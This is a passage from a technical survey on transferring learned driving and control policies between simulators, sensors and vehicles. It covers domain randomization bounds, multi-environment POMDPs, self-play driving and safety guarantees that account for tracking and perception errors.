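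$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{new}}(\pi)\mid D\big]=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better. A car can make a similar mistake if it learns to recognise each training junction by its buildings and remember where traffic comes from, instead of creeping forward to look, which would work at any junction.

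Ghosh and colleagues also turned image classification into a sequential task. The decision-maker guesses the label of a picture of clothing until it is right, losing a point for each error. A standard algorithm learned to keep giving the same answer for a picture, because its first answer was always right in training, so it repeated its mistakes on new pictures. A version that moved on to its next most probable label after an error had the same training score and did better on new pictures.

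A policy can therefore be optimal in every training setting and still lack the behaviour it needs when it doesn't know enough about the setting it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Their method trains an ensemble of policies to approximately solve the epistemic POMDP, and it improved results on several games in Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels.

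### What domain randomization can guarantee

To apply domain randomization, engineers calibrate a simulator to the real system as well as they can. They then choose ranges for the uncertain quantities, such as friction, sensor noise or the other drivers' aggressiveness, and draw new values for each episode. The policy is usually a recurrent network, so that it can estimate the current values from its observations during the episode and adapt.

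Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, bound the loss for this procedure. They assume that the simulator offers $M$ fully observed models, that one of them is exactly the real system, and that training finds the best history-dependent policy for a uniform draw among them. Over $H$ steps, the policy's expected reward in the real system then falls short of the optimum by at most

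$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. $D$ limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. If the drive is 100 times longer, the limit on the total loss grows about tenfold, so the limit on the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Going from 10 candidate models to 100 raises the limit by a factor of more than 30.

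If every pair of models differs clearly in at least one situation, a policy can identify the real model early, and the loss grows only with powers of $\log H$. Without that condition, Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ on some set of models. They stress that randomization and memory are both necessary. A policy without memory cannot tell the models apart while it runs, and in the worst case it keeps losing the same amount at every step.

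The argument behind the proof also applies to partially observed problems. Suppose some policy's loss, meaning its shortfall from the optimum, is at most $C$ in each of the $M$ models. Its total loss is then at most $MC$. The policy with the best average has a total loss no larger than that, and no loss can be negative, so its loss in any one model is at most $MC$. If the training draw gives the real model probability $w$ instead of $1/M$, the limit is $C/w$. In the traffic example, the cautious policy is within 0.4 percentage points of the better policy in both settings. Aggressive traffic has $w=0.05$, so the assertive policy's loss there is at most $0.4/0.05=8$ points, and its actual loss is 4.

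This limit is weak for rare settings. If there are 1,000 equally likely models, and some policy comes within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest possible failure rate in all of them, the limit only guarantees that the policy with the best average is within 100 points of the lowest possible rate in each model. That is true of any policy.

Continuous ranges make the problem worse, because the probability of drawing the real values exactly is zero. In that case, Chen and colleagues divide by the probability of drawing a model close to the real one. With ten independent parameters, if each must fall within a particular tenth of its range for the model to be close, that probability is $10^{-10}$.

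The assumption about $D$ excludes any model in which a crash is permanent, because $D$ is then infinite. Chen and colleagues prove that without a finite $D$ the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. A policy may have to take an action it cannot undo to find out which setting it is in.

### Regret when the sensors are noisy

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, replace the average with the smallest worst-case regret and allow hidden states. Their models are linear with normally distributed noise:

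$$x_{h+1}=Ax_h+Bu_h+w_h,\qquad y_h=Cx_h+z_h.$$

Here $x_h$ is the hidden state, $u_h$ the action and $y_h$ the reading, and the cost is a quadratic function of the readings and actions. The candidates differ in the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, so both the motion and the sensors can vary. If the real system is among the candidates and some stability conditions hold, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret costs at most

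$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\delta H}\right)$$

more than the best policy for the real system. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and $\delta$ measures the complexity of the set of candidates. Hu and colleagues also prove that a loss of order $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable for some sets.

This result does not depend on how often training would draw the real system, because the policy limits its regret in every candidate. The proof compares the policy with an algorithm that learns the system while controlling it. That algorithm must predict the next reading from past ones. If it used the entire history, $\delta$ would grow with $H$ and the bound would be vacuous. Hu and colleagues show that a window of recent readings whose length grows only with $\log H$ is enough, because the influence of older readings fades exponentially.

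Their assumptions suit some parts of driving better than others. Small corrections around a planned path are roughly linear. A driver's choice to brake or not and a house that completely hides a vehicle are far from linear, and a quadratic cost does not jump when a collision occurs. The real system must also settle down without control. A car that has drifted sideways does not return to its lane unaided, so the model would have to include a steering controller that brings it back.

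### One policy for a list of POMDPs

Work from 2025 and 2026 drops the linear models and computes policies for finite lists of POMDPs. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, define a multi-environment POMDP as $n$ POMDPs with the same states, actions and possible readings. Their transition models, observation models, rewards and initial beliefs may all differ. The aim is the policy with the highest value in its worst environment:

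$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,n\}}V_i^{\pi}.$$

The worst environment stays fixed for the whole run. Most earlier methods for robust POMDPs let an imagined opponent change the model at every step, which can make a policy far too cautious. But a fixed model does not cover fog that comes down halfway through a drive, unless the list includes an environment where the weather changes. Rewards must also use the same scale in every environment, or an environment with larger numbers will distort the choice.

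Bovy and colleagues prove that any such problem can be rewritten so that the environments differ only in their transitions and rewards. For a junction that may be clear or foggy, the construction works as follows:

1. Add the label "clear" or "foggy" to every state, so that a hidden vehicle in clear air and a hidden vehicle in fog become two states.
2. Use one observation model for both environments. It looks up the label in the state and applies the matching miss rate.
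3. Add a starting state. In one environment the first transition leads to the clear states, and in the other to the foggy ones.

The difference between the sensors is now a difference in one transition. The number of states grows roughly in proportion to the number of environments, and every policy keeps its value, so an algorithm that handles only differences in transitions can also handle fog or a different camera. The reverse conversion needs far more states because it simulates all environments side by side. For the 192-state junction model of Yildiz and colleagues, three environments would require $192^3$ states, or about 7 million.

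The policy with the best worst case across several settings may have to choose at random. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, give an example with two possible starting states and four actions. Action *a* succeeds only from one start and action *b* only from the other, so each alone has a worst-case success probability of 0, while an even mixture of the two has 0.5. An even mixture of *c* and *d* guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best action from either start. Brice and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most $n$ deterministic policies is always enough for $n$ environments. If each car in a fleet draws one of these policies at random, the guarantee applies to the average over the draws, and an individual car may have a much higher risk in the setting where its policy is weak.

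Exact solutions are available only for small problems. Bovy and colleagues alternate between a linear program, which finds the initial belief that is worst for the current solution, and a tree search, which improves the solution from that belief. They tested this on RockSample, in which a robot on a grid must find out which rocks are valuable. With 99 states and two environments, the method took 21 minutes; with three environments, it had not finished after an hour. On a smaller grid, solving for two environments together took 2.1 times as long as solving each separately, and solving for four together took 65 times as long.

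Brice and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, as it is for a single POMDP. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and discards every plan that another plan matches or beats in all environments. It took 13 minutes to solve a problem with 574 states and 35 environments, on which Bovy and colleagues' program timed out after an hour. However, that plan covered only five steps, and the longest plan Brice and colleagues tested covered seven, which is 0.7 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second.

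### Larger lists with small controllers

Limiting the policy to a small finite-state controller makes much longer lists manageable. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* defines a hidden-model POMDP as a list of models that differ in their transitions and rewards. In each round of its algorithm, RFPG, a verification program finds the model on which the current controller does worst, and RFPG then takes ten gradient steps to improve the controller on that model. The rounds repeat until time runs out. The program doesn't have to check the models one at a time, because it stores a single copy of any transition that many of them share.

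On the largest list, which had about 131,000 models, the best of the baseline methods, which worked from ten randomly chosen models, reached 64 per cent of RFPG's worst-case value. A variant that picked a random model at each iteration, much as domain randomization does, was almost as good as RFPG on a list of 140 models. On the largest list it was much worse and its results fluctuated widely, probably because random draws rarely included the models that matter for the worst case.

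RFPG becomes slow if the individual models are large, since each gradient step goes through every state. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lexpop, which instead trains a recurrent network on simulated runs and extracts a small controller that imitates it. The verification program then finds the model on which this controller performs worst, and Lexpop adds that model to the training set for the next round. The table shows typical worst-case values after an hour of computation. Higher is better, and each problem has its own scale.

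| Problem | States per model | Models | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

For the drone and moving-obstacle problems, Hudák and colleagues had to restrict RFPG to controllers with a single memory node, because it could not complete even one iteration with larger ones. Lexpop's controllers had between three and ten nodes on average. The verified value applies only to the extracted controller, and the network it imitates often performs better. In one of the larger problems, this performance gap widened as the network improved, because a controller with so few nodes could not reproduce the network's memory.

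A verified policy can still perform poorly. In the drone problem, a value of 0.59 means the drone reaches its target only 59 per cent of the time in the worst model.

### Why the guarantee ends with the list

For a fixed controller, each model on the list becomes a Markov chain, a process with known transition probabilities and no decisions left. The verification program computes the lowest value among these chains. If the real setting is on the list, the controller performs at least that well there, even if nobody knows which entry it is. Engineers also don't need to correct a filter, because the same controller runs in every setting. If a collision carries a penalty of 1, the computed value gives an upper limit on the collision probability in every listed setting.

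The calculation uses no information about any other setting. In the obstacle problem with 12,000 models, for example, RFPG optimised a controller for ten of the models. Its worst-case value was −149 on those ten and −220 on the full list. A controller that another solver had optimised for a single model had a worst-case value of −180 on the same ten and −284 on the full list.

A setting that lies between two listed ones can be worse than both. Take the busy junction from the earlier example, with a hidden vehicle on 30 per cent of approaches. Suppose the list contains clear air, where each look misses the vehicle with probability 0.10, and fog, where it does so with probability 0.40. The policy recognises both conditions without error and takes two looks in clear air and five in fog. It then pulls out in front of a hidden vehicle on 0.30 per cent of approaches in clear air and 0.31 per cent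 in fog. In haze the miss rate is 0.25, and the car mistakes the haze for clear air half the time. On those approaches it takes only two looks, and its overall failure rate is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.30\times0.25^2)+\tfrac12\,(0.30\times0.25^5)\approx0.95\%,$$

about three times the verified worst case.

Engineers can use the earlier bound for model error to extend the guarantee to settings near the listed ones, if the list is dense enough. Suppose only the miss rate is uncertain, somewhere between 0.10 and 0.40, and the car takes at most five looks. To keep the added risk below 0.1 percentage points, the list must include a value within 0.0002 of the true miss rate, so it needs 750 values to cover the range. With 750 values for each of four uncertain quantities, the list would need more than 300 billion combinations, compared with the 131,000 models that RFPG handled.

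### Self-play at large scale

Driving researchers have so far relied much more on broad simulated experience than on verified lists. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human data. In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the road users, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors.

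*TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as combining self-play with domain randomization. The same network controls cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and additional inputs vary their behaviour. Tested zero-shot, the policy beat the previous best results on three outside benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset), including in scenes recorded among human drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in Gigaflow's own long-run test. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) puts the distance at more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h.

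The three benchmarks have different maps, traffic and scoring rules, so the results are good evidence that the policy did not depend on peculiarities of Gigaflow. They provide much less evidence about how it would handle real sensor data. Yin et al. (2026), in *Pictura*, note that every road user in Gigaflow acts on a precise list of positions and lanes that hardly any on-board sensor could supply. In POMDP terms, training varied the transition model widely but left out most of what makes a real observation model difficult. Yin et al. instead render the simulated boxes and lanes from a camera's viewpoint, without realistic surfaces or lighting. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains in self-play directly from images.

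Gigaflow's transition model was also limited, because all road users, including pedestrians, move according to the same form of bicycle dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and way of choosing goals.

Human behaviour is a more serious gap. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) warns that pure self-play can produce conventions that work well among copies of the policy but not with people. Two copies might settle who goes first by a small change of speed that a human driver would not notice. *SPACeR* (2025) also treats this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and rewards behaviour to which a model of human driving assigns high probability. Gigaflow's results on recorded scenes are evidence against the strongest version of this worry.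 But when a benchmark replays recorded traffic, the human drivers cannot react to the automated car, so the test cannot show whether they would have misunderstood it.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with other software, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance, although varying their reward inputs produced the intended range of behaviour. Gigaflow's performance may therefore depend on training details that are hard to reproduce.

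### One camera policy on six benchmarks

In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI released an open policy that drives from camera images. The group's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a network with 68 million parameters that trains in less than a day on one machine with eight processors. The network learns by imitating about 1,800 hours of public recordings of human driving. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points on the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. KE:SAI left out lidar because the same policy had to run on six benchmarks, some of which do not provide it.

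Much of the training recipe is designed to prevent shortcuts of the kind in the zoo example. A network can predict most human driving by keeping its current speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. It can also steer straight for the route points, even if one lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore trains in three stages:

1. The network learns to recognise the scene from the images alone.
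2. A planner learns to drive from the scene and the car's speed, without route points.
3. The planner learns to use the route points, while the image-processing part stays fixed. Training hides each point with a probability of 91 per cent, so three-quarters of the examples contain none.

The planner also learns to choose one of several possible paths. A network that only minimises its average error at a fork would predict a path between the two lanes.

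With the same weights on all six benchmarks, the policy performed about as well as the best published policies that were also trained only by imitation and not tuned for a particular benchmark. Earlier fully open policies either used a single benchmark or needed separate weights for each. In the simulator AlpaSim, the policy also scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which had 80,000 hours of training data. This comparison is not entirely zero-shot, because about seven hours of KE:SAI's training data came from AlpaSim's training scenes.

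### From simulators to roads

Testing a policy on several simulators can reveal that it relies on the quirks of one of them. If the policy succeeds on all of them, such reliance is unlikely, which is a good reason to proceed to road tests. Success does not establish a failure rate for roads, because the benchmarks report scores on their own scales.

Six is also a small number of settings. Even if the benchmarks were a random sample of the places where the car might drive, six successes out of six would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with failure in up to 39 per cent of those places. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 successes in a row. Benchmarks are also not a random sample. Several may use recordings from the same few cities and leave out the same events, so the same fault can go undetected in all of them.

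A very low incident rate in simulation is also little evidence of how a policy will handle hazards that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a policy has one incident per 3 million kilometres in simulation, but once every 100,000 kilometres on real roads it also meets a situation that the simulator lacks and the policy cannot handle. It would then have 31 incidents per 3 million kilometres on the road, and further training in the same simulator could at best remove one of them.

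## Separating the policy from sensors and vehicle dynamics

Broad training is meant to prepare a policy for many sensors and vehicles, but engineers can also build the system so that the policy doesn't deal with either directly. A perception layer turns raw sensor data into a simpler description, such as a map of the road surface or a list of nearby vehicles. The policy uses this description to choose a path, and a controller computes the steering and throttle needed to follow it.

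During a transfer, engineers can adapt the perception layer to a new camera and the controller to a new vehicle while leaving the policy unchanged. The perception layer should keep the policy's observation model roughly constant between settings, and the controller should do the same for the part of the transition model that describes the car's own motion.

| Layer | Changes it can absorb | Problems it cannot correct |
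|---|---|---|
| Perception | Lighting, weather, surface textures, a different camera | Objects it misses or misplaces |
| Policy | Road layouts and traffic similar to those in training | Unfamiliar driving habits and traffic rules |
| Controller | Weight, tyres, steering response, side wind | An unsafe path, or one the vehicle cannot physically follow |

Separating the policy from sensors and vehicle dynamics helps little when the policy is transferred to a city with more aggressive drivers, because neither perception nor control deals with how other people drive.

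Layers also make training easier. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning directly from raw sensor data is still unstable and needs a lot of experience.

### From a simulator to a small truck

In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a policy in the CARLA simulator and used it, without further training, to drive a one-fifth-scale truck. Their perception network labels every pixel of the camera image as "road" or "not road". The policy receives this labelled image and an instruction to turn left, go straight or turn right. It outputs the directions of two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A PID controller, which corrects an error according to its current size, accumulated total and rate of change, then steers towards the nearer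 waypoint.

Müller and colleagues used the same perception network in the simulator and on the truck, rather than the perfect road labels the simulator could have supplied, so the policy learned from the kind of imperfect labels it would receive outdoors. They trained the network on Cityscapes, a public collection of real street images. On a score where 100 means perfect labels, it reached 92.2 on simulated images and 87.4 on real ones. A network trained on simulated images reached 97.5 on simulated images but only 56.7 on real ones.

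Müller and colleagues compared designs with and without each layer in CARLA, training them in one town in clear weather and testing them in a second town and under clouds after rain. A network that turned images directly into steering and throttle fell to a quarter of its original success rate in the second town and completed no trips in the new weather. A similar network that output waypoints instead succeeded about twice as often in the second town but also failed every trip in the new weather. A design with the perception layer but no waypoints completed some trips in the new weather, although it performed poorly overall. The design with both layers did best in the new weather in both towns.

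In 11 trials of 10 to 50 metres on the real truck, the layered system completed 82 per cent, and all 11 when the training images had included random changes in colour and missing pixels. The best network without a perception layer completed 27 per cent. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, the layered system missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt, had ten minor incidents such as scraping the kerb, and once got stuck on a kerb.

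These results show that the policy could follow real roads, but they provide little evidence about its safety in traffic. The training data contained no other vehicles or pedestrians. Using only two pixel labels helps the policy transfer, but it removes information the policy would need in a city, including lane markings, signs, traffic lights and the difference between a pedestrian and a wall.

### Following an imagined car

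A controller can compensate for a different vehicle if the policy's path still makes sense for it. Xu, Tang and Tomizuka (2018), in *Zero-shot Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy Transfer for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this idea as follows:

1. The system observes the target car's situation and places an imaginary copy of the source car in it.
2. The old policy drives the imaginary car for a short time, which produces a path with positions, headings and speeds.
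3. A controller steers the target car along that path.
4. After one time step, the system observes the new situation and repeats the process.

The controller includes a disturbance observer, which compares the car's measured motion with the motion that a model of the source car predicts from the same steering. It treats the difference as a disturbance, such as side wind or an unexpected tyre response, and adjusts the steering to cancel it. A filter limits the correction to disturbances that change slowly.

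Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on vehicles whose weight, dimensions, tyres and other properties differed from the source car's by up to 20 per cent. In separate tests they applied a side force of 5,000 newtons, enough to accelerate the source car sideways at up to 2.78 m/s². Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and ended early if the car hit something or strayed too far from its lane. The table gives the average number of steps completed over ten runs.

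| Task | Old policy, changed vehicle | Old policy, side force | Policy with tracking controller, either change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lane | 926 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changing lanes | 776 | 963 | 1,000 |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 749 | 735 | 1,000 |

The method assumes that the source car's path suits the target car's task and that the target car can follow it. If a small car can stop in 30 metres and a loaded van needs 40, no controller can make the van follow the small car's braking path. Xu and colleagues also assumed perfect observations, and the only other vehicle in their tests kept a constant speed. They could not guarantee that the controller would remain stable, because their design used a linear model and the simulated car was nonlinear.

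Good tracking also depends on the sensors. *From Simulation to Reality* (Kellerman, 2026) compared three tracking controllers on a small racing car. The fastest in simulation failed on the real car, and another worked only after Kellerman added filtering and compensation for delays. Errors in the car's position estimate and limited onboard computing power were major causes. The simplest controller, which steers towards a point further along the path, transferred smoothly.

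### Training with perception errors

*Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes moving a policy from WiseMove, a simple two-dimensional simulator, to WiseSim, which reproduces the dynamics and software of a real test car. Perception errors caused more trouble than any other difference between the simulators. Examples include delayed detections, limited detection range and objects hidden behind others.

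A policy trained in WiseMove with even a crude model of the perception errors did better in WiseSim than carefully written rules. Randomizing the training environment improved the policy further, and failures due to perception errors fell from 10 to 2.75 per cent. In *Closing the Modelling Gap*, a thesis on the same work, Balakrishnan reports that the policy relied less on measured velocity than the rules did, because that measurement was unreliable in the target simulator. A policy can therefore learn to allow for perception errors it cannot correct. However, both settings were simulators, and the remaining 2.75 per cent would be far too high for a car on a public road.

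Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy an explicit estimate of how uncertain its inputs are. Nearby objects with confident detections have the most influence on its actions. During training, the policy tries fewer random actions when uncertainty is high. To prepare it for a new town, further training aligns three things between the settings: the actions it chooses, the objects that influence it most and its typical level of uncertainty.

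Uddin and colleagues trained the policy in one CARLA town in heavy rain and fog at night. After they adapted it to a second town, it completed 85.0 per cent of trips there, with one collision every 200 kilometres. Without the alignment step, its driving score in that town fell from 214 to 194. It completed every trip in a third town without further training, but 91.2 per cent in the original town, so the third town's routes may have been easier.

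Giving uncertain detections less influence can be dangerous in fog, where a faint detection may be the only sign of a pedestrian. The policy's general caution under uncertainty may compensate for this. But uncertainty estimates attached to detected objects provide no information about objects the car fails to detect.

### Replacing observations with rewards

*Reward as Observation* avoids the difference between sensors by giving the policy only its recent actions and the rewards that followed, with no sensor readings. A recurrent network uses this history to choose the next action. In a racing game, for instance, the reward depends on the car's heading error and its distance from the next waypoint. If the reward falls after a steering movement, the policy can correct the movement without observing the track.

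In the original game, this policy achieved 70 per cent of the performance of one that received the full state. It also drove in a three-dimensional version of the game without retraining. Performance fell even in the simpler task of moving a point towards a target, from 99 per cent of the optimum in one dimension to 57 per cent in six, because a single number per step contains too little information about a complex state.

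If the dynamics and rewards are identical in both settings, the reward-based policy faces the same problem in each, and its collision probability carries over exactly. On a real road, though, the car has to calculate the reward itself. To calculate a reward that falls as it approaches a hidden pedestrian, the car would need to know where the pedestrian is, which is the original perception problem. The racing policy also sometimes left the centre of the track to obtain more informative rewards, which would be risky in traffic. The method can instead use the reward-based policy to train a new policy that works from the target's sensors, but the new policy acts differently, so the old one's collision probability does not carry over to it.

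### A safety guarantee for imperfect tracking

The methods so far have test results but no guarantee for the layered system as a whole. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain's *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2024) derives transfer guarantees that depend on the controller's stability. Their *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends this approach to the probability of staying safe.

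The full model has two parts. The outer state $s_t$ contains everything that determines safety, such as the car's position relative to other road users. The inner state $x_t$ describes something the controller has to adjust, such as the actual angle of the front wheels. The inner state affects the outer state but not the other way round. The outer part has an input $a_t$, such as an acceleration, and the inner part has an input $u_t$, such as the force of the steering motor.

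The policy is trained in a reduced model that leaves out the inner dynamics. The policy observes $s_t$ and chooses $a_t$ and a reference $x_t^*$, the desired inner state. The reduced model assumes the wheels are already at the desired angle. In the full system, a controller $K$ chooses $u_t=K(x_t^*,x_t)$ to turn them toward that angle.

Over a run of $H$ steps, the guarantee uses the following quantities:

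- $\delta$ is the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in the reduced model.
- $e_t=\mathbb{E}\|x_t-x_t^*\|_P$ is the average tracking error at step $t$, and $e_0$ is its initial value. The matrix $P$ sets how much each component of the error counts.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, limits the share of the tracking error that remains after one step if the reference does not change.
- $\beta$, a positive number, limits the new error caused by each unit of change in the reference.
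- $D$ is an upper limit on the total expected change in the reference over the whole run.
- $L$ limits how much the probabilities of the next outer state change, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the inner state.

The central assumption is that the controller reduces old errors faster than they can build up:

$$e_t\le \alpha\,e_{t-1}+\beta\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the expected size of the latest change in the reference, measured on the same scale as the tracking error.

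The two models must also start from the same distribution of outer states and behave identically whenever the inner state equals the reference. Rabiei and colleagues then prove that

$$\Pr(\text{safe at every step})\ge 1-\delta-\frac{L(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The proof combines four facts:

1. In the reduced model, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at most $\delta$.
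2. At step $t$, the tracking error changes the probabilities of the next outer state by at most $Le_t$ on average.
3. The initial error shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ at each step, so it contributes at most $e_0/(1-\alpha)$ to the sum of all tracking errors. The errors caused by changes in the reference shrink in the same way and contribute at most $\beta D/(1-\alpha)$.
4. As in the general collision bound, the probability of staying safe can differ between the two models by at most the sum of the mismatches at each step.

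The general bound uses the largest mismatch at every step, whereas this one lets the mismatch fade while the reference stays constant.

### What the guarantee is worth for a car

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that $\delta=0.01$, $L=0.02$ per degree of wheel angle, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $e_0=0.1$ degrees. On a gentle stretch of road where the desired wheel angle changes by a total of 2 degrees, the probability of staying safe is at least

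$$1-0.01-\frac{0.02\,(0.1+0.5\times2)}{1-0.5}=0.946.$$

If the car makes a sharp turn at a junction, moving its wheels to 25 degrees and back, then $D=50$. The last term rises to 1.004 and the guarantee becomes meaningless. With a much better controller, $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, the lower limit for the turn is 0.887 before subtracting $\delta$ and 0.877 after. To keep the loss below one in a million even on the gentle stretch with no initial error, the controller would need a $\beta$ below 0.000025.

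Since $D$ adds up every change in the reference, it usually grows with the length of the trip. Engineers can train the policy to a stricter $\delta$ to leave room for tracking errors, as Rabiei and colleagues suggest, but this doesn't help once the tracking term alone exceeds the permitted risk. A smoother policy reduces $D$, but a car that must swerve around a pedestrian still needs a large change in its reference.

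The separation into inner and outer states is also only approximate for a car. A car's response to steering depends on its speed, which most driving models would include in the outer state. It also depends on the road surface, so a patch of ice makes the inner dynamics depend on where the car is. Engineers would have to include speed and grip in the inner state or find a single $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that hold for all the relevant conditions.

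### The quadrotor experiment

Rabiei and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, not on a car. The outer state was the quadrotor's position and velocity, and the policy observed both exactly. The inner state was its pitch angle and pitch rate. The policy chose a desired pitch angle, and a controller applied the torque to reach it.

The aircraft had to fly to a target without crossing a boundary that ran through the target itself, so even a small overshoot could be unsafe. The team varied two controller settings: the natural frequency, which determines how quickly the controller reacts, and the damping ratio, which determines how well it suppresses oscillations. They ran 100 flights for each combination. Violations occurred only when the natural frequency was at most 5 radians per second and the damping ratio was at most 0.6, which was also where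 tracking errors were largest.

The experiment supports the link between tracking and safety but does not test the numerical bound, which Rabiei and colleagues do not calculate for the quadrotor. Their equations of motion contain no random disturbance, so any difference in pitch is certain to produce a different next state, and no finite $L$ exists. They also trained with a limit of 0.025 on the average cost per step, which is weaker than the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in a whole flight.

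### When perception drops an object

Perfect tracking would not change the main danger in the earlier fog example, where the car pulls out in front of a hidden vehicle on 4.8 per cent of approaches because its filter uses an incorrect sensor model. Setting $e_0$ and $\beta$ to zero removes the tracking term from the guarantee, but the car then follows its planned path exactly, even when that path is dangerous.

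A controller can correct a tracking error because it can measure the difference between the desired and actual motion, but a missed pedestrian creates no such difference. If perception produces the same description for an empty road and for a road with an undetected pedestrian, the policy chooses the same path in both cases. A tracker can keep track of an object after an earlier detection, and a cautious policy can slow down whenever visibility is poor, but neither can recover the position of an object that perception has never reported.

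Errors in an object's estimated position can be as dangerous as missed detections. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) built perception-error models for three sensor setups and ran each 500 times in a scenario where a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. With only a front camera, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of runs. With lidar, or with all the sensors combined, it never did. Detection rates alone would not have revealed this difference, because the camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar system. However, the camera system's position errors were so large that the car did not recognise the coming collision.

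### Extending the guarantee to the sensors

To include perception in the guarantee, engineers would have to train and test the policy in a reduced model that produces realistic perception errors. The policy would choose its actions from the history of these imperfect readings instead of the true outer state. The same coupling argument as before then gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe at every step})\ge 1-\delta_{\text{perc}}-H d_Z-\frac{L(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

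Here $\delta_{\text{perc}}$ is the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps under simulated perception errors, and $d_Z$ is the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real readings at any step. This extension assumes that the inner state does not affect the readings, an assumption that fails if hard braking tilts the camera. The limits on tracking errors and reference changes must also hold when perception is imperfect. A detection that flickers on and off can make the policy change its path repeatedly, which increases $D$.

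For $d_Z$ to be small, the perception-error model must reproduce several properties of the real system:

- The probability of a miss must depend on the object and its surroundings. Piazzoni and colleagues divide the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility in each cell. Their model does not include weather or surface colour, which can also affect detection.
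- Errors must persist realistically. In the same model, the probability of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it one step earlier. Longer-lasting causes, as with the correlated misses behind a parked truck, need their own hidden variables.
- The model must include errors in position and speed, as well as delays. Piazzoni and colleagues model position errors for detected objects, but their real-world annotations are half a second apart and cannot show what happens in between.
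- Phantom objects and errors that affect several objects together must also appear. A model that alters each real object separately cannot produce them.

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) addressed the last problem in *EMPERROR* with a neural network that generates errors for a whole scene at once. They then searched for plausible errors that would make a learned planner choose a path into another road user. For one camera detector, this raised the share of scenes with a planned collision from 3.36 to 6.20 per cent. The errors were generally no larger than those of real detectors. Such a search can find dangerous combinations of errors that random tests rarely produce, but it does not give their probability, which the guarantee needs.

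The model must also match perception in the target setting. Piazzoni and colleagues fitted theirs to recordings from Boston and Singapore, and note that full validation would require physical tests. If engineers moved the same perception system to a snowy city, they would have to compare the model with detections there before they could assign a value to $d_Z$.

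## Continuing to learn in the new setting under safety limits

A car that keeps training in the target setting has to collect data while its policy still contains the errors that training is meant to remove.

### Why the first hours are the riskiest

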